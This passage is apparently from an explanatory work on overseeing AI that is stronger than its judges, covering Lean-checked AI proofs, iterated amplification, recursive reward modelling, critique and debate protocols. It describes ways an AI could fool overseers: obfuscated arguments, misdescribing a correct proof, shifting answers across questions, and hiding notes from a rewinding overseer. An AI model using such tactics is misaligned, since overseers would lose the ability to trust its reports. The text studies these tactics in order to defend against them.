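Others put more weight on knowing the answer. Cutts argues that anyone who trusts Lean to verify proofs has to accept this one, and compares AI to a telescope that lets mathematicians see further than they could alone. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability. Cutts also quotes an opposing view from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year earlier of a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists."

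There is a good argument that settling whether the Riemann hypothesis is true was an advance in itself. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume it. A mathematician who has proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then X" can now conclude X, by the same rule the kernel uses to get from $f$ and $a$ to $f(a)$. This doesn't require understanding Alpöge's proof. Results that assume the hypothesis for wider families of functions than Dirichlet's still depend on an unproved assumption.

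The proof was also useful before many people could have understood it. According to McBurnett, Axiom extended the method to further families of functions within ten days, although its result still depends on three published theorems that it hasn't formalised. The extension is some evidence that an unread proof can lead to new results. But De Toffoli and Duede are concerned with what human mathematicians can learn from a proof, and an extension by an AI company does little to address that concern.

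#### First attempts at an explanation

Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), appeared almost at once. It describes one very difficult estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate shows that, on long stretches arbitrarily far along the number line, certain weighted sums over primes do not rise much more than $\sqrt{x}$ above their expected value. The first step is to show that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict this estimate. The second uses the zeta function's symmetry to rule out zeros to the left, apart from the ones at −2, −4 and so on.

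The estimate itself is much harder to explain. Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, produced a 265-page guide within two days, but its central inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. These hypotheses help a reader see what the argument needs, and the guide openly states what is missing.

The Lean certificate does not cover explanations like this one. An AI could misdescribe a correct proof, and an overseer who accepted the description would believe something false about a true theorem. Tao adds that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial points and hurries past the new ideas. It can also be too polished to show which steps were hard. When a human author struggles with a step, the writing usually shows it, and readers know where to slow down.

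### Simpler proofs after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

People sometimes reach an understandable proof much sooner. One example concerns 3-SAT, a version of the earlier puzzle of setting switches to meet a list of conditions, in which each condition involves at most three switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, no method can solve every 3-SAT problem with $n$ switches in fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps.

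OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that for any $\delta > 0$, however small, the algorithm needs fewer than $2^{\delta n}$ steps once $n$ is large enough. This can still be far too slow to be practical, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

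The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's result came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Lean proof probably helped them, because it showed that the kind of algorithm they were looking for existed. Many computer scientists had believed that it didn't, and searching for one without the proof could have wasted years.

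The Riemann proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days, but a shorter Lean file isn't necessarily easier to understand. The proof's readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one. The subject may explain some of the difference in how quickly people digested the two results. The refutation depends on an algorithm, which other researchers can try to rebuild in their own way, whereas the Riemann proof appears to use a lot of modern number theory. With only two cases, it is hard to predict how quickly people will digest the next one.

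The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also disproved its stronger version. Many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed one or the other, and they lost their support, as The New York Times's *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) describes. Some of those problems may still be hard, but researchers now need other reasons to think so.

### What the lattice theorems meant for cryptography

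On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which should protect data even against quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. Lean had checked the proofs, so readers could be confident that the theorems were true. Organisations that use lattice cryptography needed to know whether their data was still safe.

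The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which means in roughly

$$2^{(\log_2 n)^c}$$

steps for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. This grows much more slowly than $2^n$, so in theory it is a large improvement on an exponential attack. Deployed systems use particular sizes, however, and there the constant matters enormously. Suppose $n$ is 1,024. If $c$ were 2, the formula would give $2^{100}$ steps. If $c$ were 3, it would give $2^{1000}$, hardly better than the $2^{1024}$ of trying everything. Both algorithms would be quasi-polynomial, and Lean could certify either theorem without anyone having worked out what an attack would cost on a real machine.

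Someone also has to decide whether the problems in the theorem are the ones that protect real data. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST, said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

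The panel also expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue their move to post-quantum cryptography. A proof assistant could not check the forecast or the advice, so anyone deciding whether to act on them had to rely on the cryptographers' judgement.

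## Dividing the judgement into smaller parts

Lean can check a proof of 17 million lines because it checks one small step at a time. *Amplification* applies a similar idea to judgements that nobody can write in a formal language. An overseer who can't judge a whole output splits the question into parts, AI helpers answer the parts, and the overseer combines the answers.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called *iterated amplification*. The method is meant for tasks like designing a city's transit system, where no one person can take in everything that matters and the results take years to appear.

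### The training loop

Let $H$ be a person and $X$ a model that can't yet answer anything. A round of training goes like this:

1. $H$ receives a question $Q$ and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of $X$ answers the smaller question. $H$ reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. $H$ combines what the copies said into an answer $A$ to the original question.
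4. $X$ learns to give $A$ directly when it receives $Q$.

The next round uses the improved $X$. If $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ stands for the person working with copies of $X$, each new model learns to imitate the person working with copies of the previous one:

$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X_n)$$

In the early rounds the copies give useless answers, so $H$ can answer only easy questions, and $X$ learns to answer those. $H$ can then leave the easy parts of slightly harder questions to $X$, so $X$ gradually learns to answer harder ones. To save $H$'s time, a second model learns how $H$ splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

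AlphaZero learned chess in much the same way, by searching through many continuations and training its network to predict what the search found. But in chess the result of the game shows whether the search was good. Amplification has no outside score, so its only standard is implicit in how $H$ splits questions and combines answers. If $H$ never asks what a transit system would cost, no later round will correct the omission.

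Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, a rule $\sigma$ shuffles 64 items, and the model has to say where item $x$ ends up after many shuffles. This splits neatly:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

We can find where $x$ goes after 32 shuffles by finding where it goes after 16, then where the item in that position goes after another 16. The model learned to solve all five problems almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiment used a fixed program in place of $H$, so it couldn't show whether people can split real problems.

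### Humans consulting HCH

If the learning were perfect and the loop ran forever, the result would be HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a person with a machine that answers each question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In effect, the person consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies. Christiano's essay *Humans Consulting HCH* calls this the best precisely specified model so far of "a human's enlightened judgment", but also "a pretty problematic model".

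*Factored Cognition*, a project page by the research organisation Ought, gives a more concrete version. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 very fast copies of themselves, who also get 15 minutes each. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, 10,101 people contribute about 2,500 hours of thought. But each of them has only 15 minutes to understand anything, and it isn't obvious that such people could judge work in a field that takes years to learn.

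Answering every subquestion in the tree would take too much work to do for each question. Amplification trains a model to approximate the answer the full process would produce, while debate follows only one branch.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version in which the helpers assist with scoring. People train a first AI on a task they can judge unaided. That AI then helps them judge a second AI on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, a person training an AI to write fantasy novels could use helpers that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The person reads their reports and scores the novel.

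This is closer to what an overseer of superhuman work needs. In the 2018 experiments, $X$ learned to copy answers that $H$ and the helpers had put together. An AI that learns from scores can produce answers that $H$ and the helpers could not have written, if they can recognise those answers as good.

Leike and colleagues warn that the list of things to check must be complete, because the new AI may do anything with an aspect that nobody scores. If no helper checks for copying from existing books, a plagiarised novel could score very well. They suggest having another AI look for omissions. They also leave open whether mistakes by one AI lead to larger mistakes in the next.

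### A worked example

Suppose an AI designs a trial of a new painkiller. It claims the design improves on the usual one because patients would record their pain at home instead of travelling to a clinic. The overseer isn't a specialist in drug trials, so they split the judgement into smaller parts.

One part is whether there are enough patients. The AI proposes 400 in each group, and expects 50% of those on the drug to get relief, compared with 40% of those on a dummy pill. The standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference is

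$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385$$

so 400 is enough. A helper can work this out without knowing anything about the drug. Other helpers can compare the dose with earlier studies, look up known side effects, and check that the drug and the dummy pill look identical.

Suppose the helper on side effects reports that the drug turns urine orange, which is harmless, and another helper confirms the pills look identical. Both are right, but the trial has a serious fault because patients with orange urine will guess they are taking the drug, and people who believe they are taking a painkiller tend to report less pain. The trial could find a benefit even if the drug did not relieve pain.

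An overseer who read both reports together might notice this, but it would be much easier to miss with 100 reports. The overseer could add the question "could a side effect show patients which pill they got?", but only after thinking of the problem.

Deciding whether the design is better than the usual one is still a single judgement. Patients at home save a journey but may get help later if they react badly. Helpers can estimate how often that would happen, but someone has to decide whether the convenience is worth it. Christiano and colleagues expect a similar judgement to remain with transit systems, and hope that $X$ will learn people's value judgements from how they combine the answers. In safety research, combining the answers can be difficult even when everyone shares the same values, because separate pieces of evidence are often correlated.

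### How mistakes add up

Amplification assumes that the overseer can divide the question without losing anything, and that a helper can judge each part without seeing the rest. The painkiller trial breaks that second assumption, because its fault lies between two parts that each look fine. Amplification also assumes that mistakes don't build up, which is hard to achieve with many parts. If helpers judge each of 100 parts correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 judgements are correct is

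$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

Suppose three helpers judge each part and the majority decides. A part now goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, so

$$P(\text{part wrong}) = 3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003, \qquad (1-0.0003)^{100} \approx 97\%$$

If the three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 37%. Even a little overlap reduces the benefit of having three. If all three share a tenth of their mistakes and the rest are independent, the figure is about 88%.

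How much a helper's mistake matters depends on how the overseer combines the helpers' answers. An overseer who assigns one helper to each part and rejects the output if any helper reports a flaw would wrongly reject 63% of sound outputs because of false alarms, but would accept an output with one bad part less than 1% of the time. This strict rule protects well against accepting flawed outputs, as long as the flaw is inside one of the parts and not between them.

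Mistakes may not be random. In a large tree of smaller judgements, people have to choose which answers to pass upwards, and they may choose a wrong answer because it is more persuasive than the correct one.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models on questions relevant to overseeing AI. The correlation between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60, where 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation between the errors of people and models was 0.41. A person can therefore be a more useful second checker than another model of similar accuracy.

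### Summarising whole books

OpenAI has tried dividing the task of summarising a book into smaller parts. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at a time, and the novels in its training set averaged more than 100,000 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had it summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book.

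People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised. Higher up the tree, that text was itself a set of summaries. They therefore didn't have to read the books, which would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive.

To test the result, people read 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and over 15% got a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than those from any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final summary.

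Some of these mistakes came from the division itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A person judging a summary further up the tree couldn't have spotted the mistake by comparing that summary with the text it was based on, because that text already contained the mistake. They could have traced the claim back to the original passage, but only if something had made them doubt it.

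Wu and colleagues describe a related problem. A novel may build up love or resentment through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The book's main theme can then be lost even if every chapter summary is accurate, so having three people check every passage would not solve the problem.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested divided judgement with people in every role. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one of the smaller claims with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

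Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. A strict rule would be expected to produce few wrong acceptances and many wrong rejections, as happened here. But the researchers chose the cut-offs for passing a step after seeing the data, aiming for few wrong acceptances. Another setting gave 55% accuracy, only slightly better than the 51% from rejecting every claim. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

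With a less strict cut-off, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only these quotations had little reason to object. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

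### Tests in 2026

In recent experiments, an AI usually divides the judgement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split each question on which it had little confidence into parts, about nine on average. People without specialist training answered the parts the model was unsure about, and the model combined the results.

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on looking up facts. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. These figures are very uncertain because the eight tests had only 122 questions in total, so a single question was worth about seven points on average.

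Dividing the judgement brought no gain on three tests of spotting deception, and Xu and colleagues found a likely reason. People were supposed to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. When the conversation was about gardening, for example, GPT-5-mini split up the gardening advice and left out the AI's behaviour. The helpers could have answered every part correctly without considering whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

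In the larger study by Shi and colleagues, with 416 people, the model had to explain how each part was relevant to the overall aim. People's accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% without help to 64.5%. But on questions Gemini got wrong on its own, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also accepted more unsafe plans for AI agents, 15.1% compared with 10.3%.

This probably happened because people were mostly approving the model's work. The model filled in the parts it was confident about, which made up 96% of the parts on one test of cultural knowledge. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove that the model's help caused the change. The result is still worrying, because a person who repeats the model's mistakes adds nothing as a second checker. An overseer might do better by writing the list of parts and answering some of them before seeing the model's answers.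 In Christiano's original proposal, a person also chose the questions.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) divides up the user's instructions rather than the task. The user makes a series of small choices instead of describing a complicated product in full, and the system carries each preference forward. This helps people say what they want, but they still have to judge whether the result matches it.

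*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the judgement by expertise when a task is hard to split into parts. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to say that it isn't heart disease. Overseers can use such answers to estimate an AI's accuracy. If there are ten possible diagnoses and an expert rules out one of the nine wrong ones at random, a wrong answer from the AI has a one in nine chance of being ruled out. So if experts rule out the AI's answer in 2% of cases, the AI is wrong in about 18%. This method can show how reliable the AI is overall, but it will miss most individual mistakes.

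### Whether insight can be divided

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produced nearly 3,900 results, often through sudden insight. When a friend asked how he had solved a puzzle about house numbers, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubts that any number of people reasoning in small explicit steps could reproduce such intuitions. If they can't, they may be unable to work out what an AI with similar intuitions knows.

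Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. The person splits questions only to produce training data, and the trained model can find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. The split also doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can learn from ten copies working together if they do even slightly better than one. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model that share the goal of solving the same problem should have less internal conflict than people do.

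But if a model is trained to match the person's combined answer, an insight that the person and helpers couldn't reach would count as a mistake. The helpers could try to work out how the model arrived at it, though a commenter on the Ramanujan post points out that this could take far more effort than the model's reasoning did.

Scoring has an advantage here, because the overseer only has to confirm the insight. The post accepts that step-by-step reasoning is good enough to verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. Some took a long time, and in 2012 researchers were still finding that passing remarks in his notebooks were deep results that nobody had suspected. An overseer with a month to decide would have had to reject some of his results or accept them without proof.

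## How critique and debate are meant to help a weaker judge

Splitting a judgement into parts doesn't help if nobody asks about the part with the flaw. A *critic*, an AI that looks for flaws in another AI's output, can tell the overseer where to look. The overseer then only has to check one specific complaint, which, as Christiano argued, is usually easier than finding the flaw.

Suppose an AI writes a large change to a company's software, and a critic reports that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The overseer can check this by running the function on that input, without reading the rest of the code. But critics make mistakes, and if training rewards a critic for every complaint the overseer accepts, it may learn to make complaints that merely sound right. The overseer therefore needs to hear a reply to the critic's complaints as well.

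*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an exchange might go. The coding AI traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic objects that one step calls a library function that behaves differently. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

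### The rules of debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this kind of exchange into a training method. Two AIs (Alice and Bob) each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which improves by debating itself much as AlphaZero improved by playing itself. After training, people can ask the model a question without running a debate, because it should have learned to give answers it could defend.

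In one example of debate, two AIs argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Any of these statements might have left the judge feeling sure of the answer, so the debate continues until one AI has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

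Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an AI's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

### A ledger with 1,024 lines

Debate works especially well on some problems. Suppose Alice says that a ledger of 1,024 payments totals $500,000. She has counted a $200 payment as $1,200, so the correct total is $499,000. The judge has time to look up only one payment.

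Alice has to state a total for each half of the ledger, and the judge checks that the two add up to $500,000:

$$T(1,1024) = T(1,512) + T(513,1024)$$

Since the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and Bob picks again. Because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten splits lead to a single payment. The judge looks it up and sees $200.

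If Alice's original total had been right, Alice could have given correct totals at every split, and the last payment would have matched the ledger no matter what Bob picked. Either way, the judge does ten additions and one look-up. A ledger of a million payments would need only about ten more splits.

However, Bob has to know which half is wrong each time. If he guessed, the debate would reach the faulty payment only once in 1,024 attempts.

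### Why debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that games like this can settle any problem in the class *PSPACE*, even if the judge can do no more than a polynomial-time program. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is deciding who wins from a given Go position with perfect play, if the rules limit the number of turns.

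A computer with 100 bits of memory could run for $2^{100}$ steps without repeating itself, and no judge could read a record of them all. But one debater, Alice, can write down what the memory contains halfway through, since that takes only 100 bits. The other, Bob, says which half of her account contains a mistake, and they split that half in the same way. After 100 splits they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

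In symbols, Alice can win on question $q$ if

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\forall x_4 \cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4,\dots)=1$$

where $H$ is the judge. Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, for every reply $x_2$ by Bob, Alice has a further statement $x_3$, and so on until the judge decides for Alice. If only $x_1$ remained, this would be the definition of NP, in which one AI supplies a certificate and nobody answers it.

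The judge doesn't even have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of $s$ simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, Bob names one that is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's choice, that result and its two inputs. This takes about

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or 23 for a million operations.

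These proofs assume that both AIs have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues describe the results as analogies and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with people as the debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, *cross-examination* prevents this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since.

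They found no way to stop *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim so that neither side can tell which part is wrong. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but suppose neither debater can find them. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and argues as follows:

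- It has no prime factor below a certain number $X$.
- It has no prime factor above $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If a debater could always tell, it could find a factor by splitting the range about a thousand times. The honest debater can only guess, and will almost certainly end up in a range that contains no factor.

The honest debater could instead present the proof that the quick test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must also have a mistake that nobody has located. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who says it is wrong but can't point to the error. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one, so the judge can't tell them apart by checking a few steps.

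Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments that rely on it. They were more worried by physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string, because for every physics question they studied, they could build a false argument that they could not distinguish from an honest one.

A debater can support a false answer with a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way. After enough rounds of this, the argument probably contains several false claims that sound reasonable, and together they can support almost anything.

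Honest arguments were also long, and small doubts could defeat them. Two already had around 30 parts when less than half of each was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win. An expert may know the answer from years of experience but be unable to explain it in steps a layperson can check.

The 2018 paper raised the hope that debate could verify any argument made of understandable steps, however large. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

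### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make Alice write out every step of her argument at the start, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a mistake by going through the steps in order, so Alice can't hide it behind a claim that is too hard to check.

They proved that an honest debater can win this game with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the argument gets longer.

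People don't always give the same judgement, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a clear methodological flaw. She must predict what percentage of people would agree with that decision, say 75%. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

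This version requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to people's judgements. If no judgement's probability changes by more than $\epsilon$, the probability of the final answer must change by at most $K\epsilon$. The number of human judgements needed then grows with $K^2$, not with the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. With $K=1$, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a practical version could probably use far fewer.

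The greater difficulty is writing out the full justification. An AI that submits new software, for example, would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every reasonable objection in advance. An AI that knows something through a shortcut it can't explain may be unable to do this.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, which appeared in 2025, lets Alice split claims again but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. A round goes like this:

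1. Alice splits the claim into parts.
2. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true.
3. Alice picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that part, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too high. If a person judges the part false, Alice gains 0.9 points, and if the person judges it true, Alice loses 0.1. On average Alice gains

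$$0.1 \times 0.9 - 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0$$

so the obfuscated argument earns nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false part and would have failed nine times out of ten.

This protection also puts honest debaters at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten parts are true and Alice knows it. Bob can still give each part a 90% probability and conclude that the whole claim is probably false. Alice gains only 0.1 points by objecting that an estimate is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only to *stable* arguments, meaning that whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some fairly small number $\rho$.

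A claim that needs all ten of its parts has $\rho = 10$. By contrast, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. At least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so $\rho = 4$. An honest AI with only an unstable argument will lose. The protocol wrongly rejects some claims in order to avoid wrongly accepting others.

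The guarantee also requires that an honest Alice can answer every question the splitting could lead to. Against a dishonest Alice, the proof shows only that a Bob exists who wins on average, with a strategy that may depend on Alice's. The proof's method of constructing this Bob requires the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find such a Bob some other way. Bob's work also grows roughly as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split, which is a factor of about a billion for ten parts.

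The main theorem in the first version of the paper had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Rejecting fragile arguments

In October 2026, the same three researchers and a co-author of the original paper published a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits a claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then calculates $\rho$ from how the conclusion depends on the parts. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that part.

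Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when fewer than half do. She must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supporting it. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a paper picked at random from that list will be misreported at least a quarter of the time. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

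With $d$ rounds of splitting, each debate catches a false claim with probability at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^{d}$$

For $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$ this is 1 in 64, so 300 debates would catch the claim more than 99% of the time. Each debate ends with at most one human judgement. If every split had 99 parts, checking them all would take 970,299 judgements.

This guarantee applies to every question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Honesty is also each AI's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

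Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on these problems if its only access to human judgement is through asking people questions. If an argument has 1,000 steps and fails when any one of them is wrong, debate saves no work compared with checking every step. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the AIs prove such claims in Lean and using debate for the rest. The AIs can't do this for a business strategy in which every step has to succeed, though the overseer could ask for a strategy with more independent support.

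### Learning what the judge accepts

All these results describe how debaters should play once they know what will persuade the judge, but in training they have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies this problem. In each round of its model, one AI proposes an answer and both AIs present arguments. They then learn the judge's verdict, but not whether the answer was right.

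Simply rewarding each AI for winning can fail. In the worst case, the challenger meets a perfect opponent and loses every round whatever it does. If challengers are judged only by that worst case, one that never really challenges anything is as good as any other. The proposer can then start with a wrong answer, win every round and have no reason to change it. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses that a better challenger could have avoided.

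Even then, AIs that cooperate can make fewer mistakes than AIs that oppose each other. In one constructed case, opposing AIs can give wrong answers in half of all rounds, while AIs that choose their arguments together to learn as much as possible from the judge make at most one mistake. An AI with the right answer often has to guess which of two supporting arguments the judge will accept. Honest AIs therefore lose many rounds, and a training target that allows that many losses also allows as many wrong answers.

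The researchers designed this example to separate the two approaches, so it doesn't show that cooperation is usually better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a less adversarial procedure for practical use, in which the AIs look for their main point of disagreement and acknowledge what the other side got right.

Learning is harder when the judge is fallible. Suppose cooperating AIs would make at most $d$ mistakes while learning from a perfect judge. If the judge gets $k$ rounds wrong, in some cases every learning method makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. With $d = 10$ and $k = 100$, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the system sees the correct answers apart from $k$ wrong ones, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to $k$.

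### Questioning a single AI

Debate also needs at least one AI to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider it unrealistic in some settings to assume this, or to assume that both AIs are equally capable. They instead have an overseer question a single AI that might be lying.

This can't work for every problem, because a conclusion may depend on thousands of human judgements that all have to be right. One of their conditions is therefore that the conclusion must still hold if a small share of the judgements are wrong. If it holds with up to 5% wrong, it can be false only if more than 5% are wrong. An overseer who checks 60 at random will then miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time ($0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$).

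The other condition covers judgements that follow a simple algebraic formula (a low-degree polynomial). Programmers can encode a database this way, but human opinion is unlikely to fit such a formula.

An AI could still cheat by changing its story to suit whichever judgement the overseer asks about. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* by saving the AI's state before the first question and restoring it before each later one. The AI can't know what else the overseer has asked, so it does no better than if it had fixed all its answers in advance. This fails if the AI can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind. The overseer's software also has to process a full description of the computation once beforehand.

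In a small test, Guan and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that recognises handwritten digits. The overseer consulted this program about 76 times, even for a computation that used 67 million of its judgements. The method saved running time only for computations that used more than about seven million judgements.

People can also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person who accepts a claim after it passes enough small checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. If a false claim passes each check 90% of the time, the person needs 29 checks to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%. But if they wrongly fail a true claim in 1% of checks, they will reject it about 25% of the time over 29 checks.

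This method requires knowing how often false claims pass a check and how often people make mistakes. The organiser of a conference timetable can work out the first figure by picking requirements at random, but it is hard to see where either figure would come from for a research agenda.

### What a safety case based on debate would require

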